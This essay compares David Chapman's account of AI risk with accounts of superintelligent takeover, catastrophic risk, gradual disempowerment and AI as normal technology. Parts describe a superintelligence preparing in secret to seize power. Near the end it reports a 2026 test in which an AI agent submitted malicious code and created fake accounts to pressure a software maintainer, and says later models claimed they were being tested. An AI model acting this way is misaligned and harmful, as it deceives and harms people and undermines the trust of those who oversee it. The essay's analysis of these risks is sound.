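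Older media have helped cause mass violence. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station calling for the killing of Tutsis with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the 1994 genocide. In Myanmar, hatred of the Rohingya minority spread widely on Facebook before the army began driving more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country in August 2017. Facebook later admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. But in both countries, powerful people wanted the violence and had armed men to carry it out. Army officers in Myanmar secretly ran many of the Facebook pages that spread the hatred.

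A world war would also require governments to turn unrest at home into fighting abroad. This happened in 1914, when a few young nationalists set off the First World War by killing an archduke in Sarajevo that June. They could do so only because Europe's governments had alliances and mobilisation plans ready. The scenario, at least in the reviewer's summary, includes no equivalent of those alliances and plans, which makes this its most speculative step.

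Chapman meant some of this to sound ridiculous. One otherwise admiring reader found the second detailed scenario, in the chapter "What an AI apocalypse may look like", absurd, then learned from the next chapter that this was deliberate. Chapman probably wrote it that way because he expects AI to make events incomprehensible to the people living through them, and such a disaster would not make a tidy story. He has a point, since few people in 2016 would have believed an accurate description of QAnon. But this doesn't make any particular absurd story more probable, and it makes his scenarios harder to test.

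### Institutions that can't explain themselves

According to Chapman, scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions until they collapse are "not just likely, but well under way". Timon Ruban, who reviewed Chapman's book in April 2024, describes how recommenders could cause this by undermining the shared myths on which important institutions rest. Trust in institutions has fallen, but the share of Americans who trusted the federal government most of the time had already dropped from 77% in 1964 to about a quarter by 1980, more because of Vietnam and Watergate than because of software.

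The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make a different argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), which is about the rule of law, universities and the free press. These institutions last, they argue, because people inside them develop expertise, challenge one another's decisions and build relationships, which lets the institutions change without losing their legitimacy. They think AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people. A junior lawyer who asks a chatbot instead of a senior colleague gets an answer faster, but the colleague never learns that the junior is confused about the law, and neither of them notices that the law itself may be unclear.

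Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue from how AI works and what institutions need, without measuring how fast any institution is declining. Their argument is strongest where an organisation lets AI replace the work through which its members learn, and weaker where people use AI for routine tasks and spend the time they save with students or witnesses.

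Some evidence supports the part about expertise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI before and after the technology was introduced. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. A drop of six percentage points means a lot of missed growths, but this was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

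An institution can fail badly when it trusts software it does not understand, even if that software is not AI. From 1999, the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing, and the Post Office believed the reports. Over the next 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, many of them in cases brought by the Post Office. Managers insisted that the system was reliable, and the law in England presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary.

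Horizon supports Chapman's view that software can do serious harm without being intelligent. It also supports the objection that he underestimates how well people adapt. Branch managers organised, journalists investigated, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions. But some of the victims had died by then. Investigators were also able to establish what the software had done wrong, which might not be possible with a large neural network.

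### Helplessness and revolt

The last step in the scenario has the least evidence. A mild form of the helplessness that Chapman predicts may already exist. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of dozens of countries, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Some said they could do nothing with the information, while others were tired of reading about wars. But people who skip the news may still vote, work and look after their neighbours.

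Britain also had a small revolt in spring 2020, when people set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts because they believed a theory, popular on social media, that 5G signals were linked to Covid-19. One of the masts served a temporary hospital in Birmingham, where patients could not have visitors and needed their phones to speak to their families. Much as Chapman describes, the arsonists attacked a system that people depended on, for reasons that made no sense. Engineers repaired the damage, and the phone network survived. For a revolt to become a catastrophe, people would have to destroy essential systems faster than others could repair them, and no protest against AI or any other digital technology has come close to that.

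## How Chapman's account differs from other accounts of AI risk

In Chapman's scenarios, software without aims of its own does the damage, with a great deal of help from people. Other writers on AI risk disagree with him about where the danger comes from, how capable AI must be to pose it, how bad the result could be and what people should do. Some of them are closer to Chapman than his division of the field into AI ethics and AI safety suggests.

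### Takeover by a superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known case that this danger is real. His orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not value what people value. Like Carlsmith, he thinks power would be useful for almost any goal. A superintelligence built to make paperclips might therefore convert everything within reach into paperclips. A 2024 article in Quillette criticises Bostrom for letting his "speculative imagination run wild" when he describes AI colonising galaxies. But readers who doubt that AI would colonise galaxies can still worry about the paperclip scenario, because losing Earth alone would be a catastrophe.

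Chapman's complaint that nobody examines in detail which powers a superintelligence would gain is unfair to Bostrom. Bostrom names six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He also describes a machine that prepares in secret until it is strong enough to act openly. But he cannot supply evidence that a machine would become that strong. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to gain extremely strong powers, and he calls the case for expecting this speculative. Milder disasters, which are the ones Chapman's account covers, might require much less.

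Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares updated the takeover argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI by training it rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what it will pursue. A superintelligence with slightly strange aims would kill everyone because it had other uses for the world's resources, not out of hatred.

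*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published by Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them. This is a good objection to the definition, and it is close to Chapman's distinction between intelligence and power. However, companies are combining the ability to predict with the ability to steer. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, describes AI agents that run Twitter accounts and vending machines. Some of these agents have persuaded people to give them a lot of money.

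Yudkowsky and Chapman both want to stop AI, but they want to stop different systems. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against building superintelligence, with inspectors to monitor powerful chips and governments ready to use force against data centres that break the rules. They think a single superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so they worry about today's systems mainly as steps towards one. Chapman wants to shut down existing and near-future AI systems because he thinks they are probably already doing more harm than good, "never mind their longer-term risks". These include recommender systems, which the treaty could leave running even if it succeeded completely.

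Chapman and his counterparts agree about specialised systems. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that narrowly focused AI can speed up the search for cures without endangering humanity. Chapman also favours narrow AI for technical work. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because his main example of a dangerous system, the recommender, is also narrow. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins should reassure him because it controls very little, rather than because it is narrow.

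### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers a wider range of dangers and sorts them by cause. People may use AI to do harm on purpose. Competition may push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisations may have accidents like the one at Chernobyl. And people may lose control of "rogue AIs" more intelligent than they are. All three researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction that Schneier signed.

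Much of their list requires neither a mind nor superintelligence. In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, but the case shows that a small change can make a useful tool dangerous. It is also a reason for Chapman to be more careful about calling narrow AI safe.

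Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to Chapman when they discuss concentrated power. They warn that a government worried about terrorists might watch everyone and keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few, and that this could entrench a totalitarian regime. The regime could control a population without millions of willing officials, and it might survive its dictator's death, when such regimes have often fallen. In Chapman's terms, the government would have created a new pool of power to guard against another.

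Hendrycks and colleagues explain social confusion differently from Chapman. In their account, propagandists and governments use persuasive AI to spread lies. Chapman expects much the same result from software that nobody is using to lie. His video recommender would be a case of what they call proxy gaming, in which an AI optimises a flawed target to an extreme. But they discuss proxy gaming under rogue AIs, a category that fits a video recommender poorly.

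Chapman differs from Hendrycks and colleagues more on remedies than on diagnosis. Hendrycks and colleagues want controlled access to the most dangerous systems, legal liability for developers, safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They call the risks "serious but not insurmountable" and hope to keep the technology's benefits. Chapman thinks people can get most of those benefits in other ways.

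### Slow loss of human influence

Chapman's account is closest to those of writers who think civilisation could fail gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and lost trust together weaken society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. A country might cope with a long power cut, for example, but not if its people had stopped believing official announcements and its banks were already in trouble.

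Chapman had published a similar account a year earlier. He too described harms that build up in ordinary institutions, and thought that problems usually treated as ethical issues could end in catastrophe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow disaster in which the world gradually loses control by optimising whatever it can measure. But Christiano was thinking about future AI, and Chapman applied the idea to systems already in use.

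In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account of why institutions would stop serving people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. About 60% of America's national income has gone to labour for over a century, and workers spend their pay on things that people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere. A government funded by taxes on AI companies then has less reason to listen to citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence it.

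Like Chapman's account, "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a catastrophe that requires no plot by machines and that people probably could not stop simply by noticing it. But its argument requires AI that can replace people in almost every kind of work, while Chapman's requires only software that people already use. The symptoms would also differ. Chapman expects universities to teach nonsense and corporations to lose track of their own strategies. In one version of gradual disempowerment, the economy grows quickly and people live comfortably while they lose their say in what it produces, so someone watching for the failures Chapman expects could miss it.

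Chapman and Kulveit and colleagues disagree most about how bad things could get. Chapman measures catastrophe against history's worst wars and oppressions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest systems of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A tyranny that ran on AI might not depend on people, so it could last indefinitely. This is a strong challenge to the word "moderate" in Chapman's "moderate apocalypse", since humanity could bear the disasters of the twentieth century partly because they ended. The challenge applies only if AI can replace soldiers, officials and farmers as well as office workers, which present systems cannot do.

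### Dangerous power in obedient machines

Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, argued in 2025 that the usual debate about rogue machines misses a more fundamental problem, which is the power that a deep understanding of nature gives to whoever has it. The physics that led to nuclear reactors also led to the bomb. An AI that far surpassed people at science might find cheap, simple ways to cause mass death, and if it faithfully obeyed its user, it would reveal them on request. Nielsen also thinks that alignment speeds up AI development by making AI more useful and profitable. He would rather see more work on kinds of safety that companies have little commercial reason to provide.

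Nielsen and Chapman both treat power as more important than the machine's intentions, but Nielsen is concerned with far more capable AI and human extinction. He also sees two obstacles to describing such disasters in detail. A detailed description might help someone cause one, and people should expect to miss possibilities that a superintelligence would see. These obstacles count against Chapman's advice to anticipate specific harms, at least for superintelligence, but the advice still makes sense for present systems. For example, a bank can list what an intruder could do with its payment system without knowing whether the intruder will be a person or a program.

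Like Chapman, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from power, but they reach very different conclusions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how organisations worked. They say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have always gained it through their tools. They would keep AI under human control and strengthen society's defences. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

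In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position after two years of fast progress. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

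Slow adoption is less reassuring for recommenders, which already reach billions of people. It also doesn't guarantee careful adoption, since an office can take ten years to install software and never understand it. Chapman disagrees with Kapoor and his co-authors mainly about institutions. They rely on courts, universities and governments to reform in time, while he, like Hartzog and Silbey, thinks AI is already weakening these institutions, which would make resilience hardest to build where people need it most.

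| Account | Source of the danger | Capability required | How bad it gets | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Large, unchecked power that people or AI can exploit | Present AI | Up to history's worst wars and oppressions; extinction possible but less likely | Shut AI down and remove what makes it powerful |
| Superintelligent takeover | A machine whose aims conflict with human ones | Far beyond human | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Bostrom: solve the control problem first. Yudkowsky and Soares: ban it |
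| Four sources of catastrophe | Misuse, competition, accidents and rogue AI | Varies from present tools to superintelligence | Mass death, lasting tyranny or extinction | Regulation, liability, restricted access and safety research |
| Slow loss of influence | Harms that accumulate, or AI that replaces the people institutions need | Present AI for Kasirzadeh; AI that can do most human work for Kulveit | Permanent loss of human influence or collapse, possibly extinction | Tackle connected risks together and protect human influence |
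| Nielsen | Dangerous knowledge, whoever holds it | AI far better than people at science | Possibly extinction | Safety work that markets neglect |
| AI as normal technology | Misuse, accidents and concentrated power | Present and near-future AI | Serious harm to society; takeover is speculative | Resilience and institutional reform |

### Chapman's practical actions

Chapman addresses his advice to the public, computer professionals, AI organisations, funders and governments. The first action he recommends is ending digital surveillance. In Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), he calls databases of personal information gathered online a main resource for harmful AI, and says that eliminating them is feasible by both technical and political means. The chapter's notes link to an August 2022 case in which American regulators sued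 the company Kochava for selling data that could be used to track people to reproductive health clinics and places of worship. Without such data, a government or a stalker would find it harder to pick out targets. Removing the data might have less effect on persuasion, because tailoring arguments to the individual brought little benefit in the chatbot experiments described earlier.

His second proposed action is to build security into computer systems and require it by law. He notes that in stories of AI doom, machines gain much of their power by breaking into other computers. He says this is easy because companies have little incentive to prevent it, so nearly all systems are "radically insecure". This proposal depends less than his others on his being right about AI, because secure computers better protect a hospital, for example, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government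 or a misbehaving AI agent. Bostrom and Hendrycks could support the proposal as readily as Chapman does.

The third is to mistrust machine learning, the technology behind current AI. Chapman calls it "inherently, unfixably unreliable" and wants people to avoid, regulate and replace it. "Unfixably" is too strong where another program can check the results, as with AI-written mathematical proofs in 2026, but it is more plausible where nobody can check an answer before acting on it.

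Chapman also wants people to recognise that AI is probably doing net harm, and to give it a bad public image so that advertising companies lose their reason to fund it. AI now has many paying customers, so bad publicity would have to put them off too. He tells readers to "spurn artificial ideology", the kind he blames on recommender systems.

The remaining action is to fight unsafe AI with science and engineering. Chapman thinks that few AI experiments properly test a hypothesis, and that researchers should find out how a trained network does its task while it is running. His example in *Gradient Dissent* is image-recognition programs, which check for vast numbers of simple surface patterns and so may mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. An engineer who knows this can predict when such a program will fail. The notes to these chapters also link to work by Chris Olah, a pioneer of research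 into the inner workings of neural networks. Many people count this research as alignment research.

### Whether alignment research is worth doing

Chapman objects to theories about controlling a future superintelligence, but not to all technical work on safety. He thinks nobody has any idea how to control a superintelligence, so he turns to problems that people can do something about.

A LessWrong reviewer objected that Chapman was too quick to call alignment theory "overly-abstract and unconcerned with plausibility". The reviewer could see why the dismissal would appeal to readers who distrust long chains of deduction, but disliked what looked like "strategic distortion of fact". Whatever Chapman's motives, the objection to his logic is reasonable. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that is a reason to study the question, unless someone can show that it has no answer. Abstract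 work sometimes becomes useful only later. Alan Turing, for example, described a general-purpose computer in 1936, years before anyone built one.

The best reply on Chapman's behalf is that many of the disasters he fears could happen even if alignment succeeded. A recommender that holds people's attention is doing what the company wanted, and Nielsen's obedient scientist does what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues, who take extinction seriously, say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent gradual disempowerment.

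Alignment can be necessary even if it isn't sufficient, just as a car needs working brakes even if its driver is drunk. Chapman's reply justifies spending more on security, privacy and institutions than the field has, but it doesn't justify giving up on alignment, particularly now that companies sell agents that can work for hours without supervision.

### An AI agent and human attackers in 2026

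In July 2026, one such agent attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

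The test shows that an agent well short of superintelligence can choose a harmful method and use deception to make it work. It does not show how often customers would see such behaviour, because the testers gave the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the test as an early sign of the problem they fear. Chapman can say that the model was dangerous because of what it could access, and that its owners should have limited that access. Both are right, but limits alone are not enough for an agent whose job requires the internet. People also need a way to make such an agent's behaviour match its stated views on right and wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. Their output also more often included claims that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave elsewhere.

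That autumn, people did far more damage with AI than the model had. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, though nobody has established how many.

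These attacks fit Chapman's view that power is dangerous in anyone's hands. The tools didn't need aims of their own, and a tool that served its user more faithfully would have made a better weapon. But the attacks fit Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about malicious use just as well, and they were far smaller than a moderate apocalypse. The British agency said the methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This strongly supports Chapman's second action and Kapoor and his co-authors' emphasis on resilience. The attacks also raise a problem for Chapman's demand to shut AI down, because many of the attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can copy and run, and closing the companies that made them would not delete the copies.
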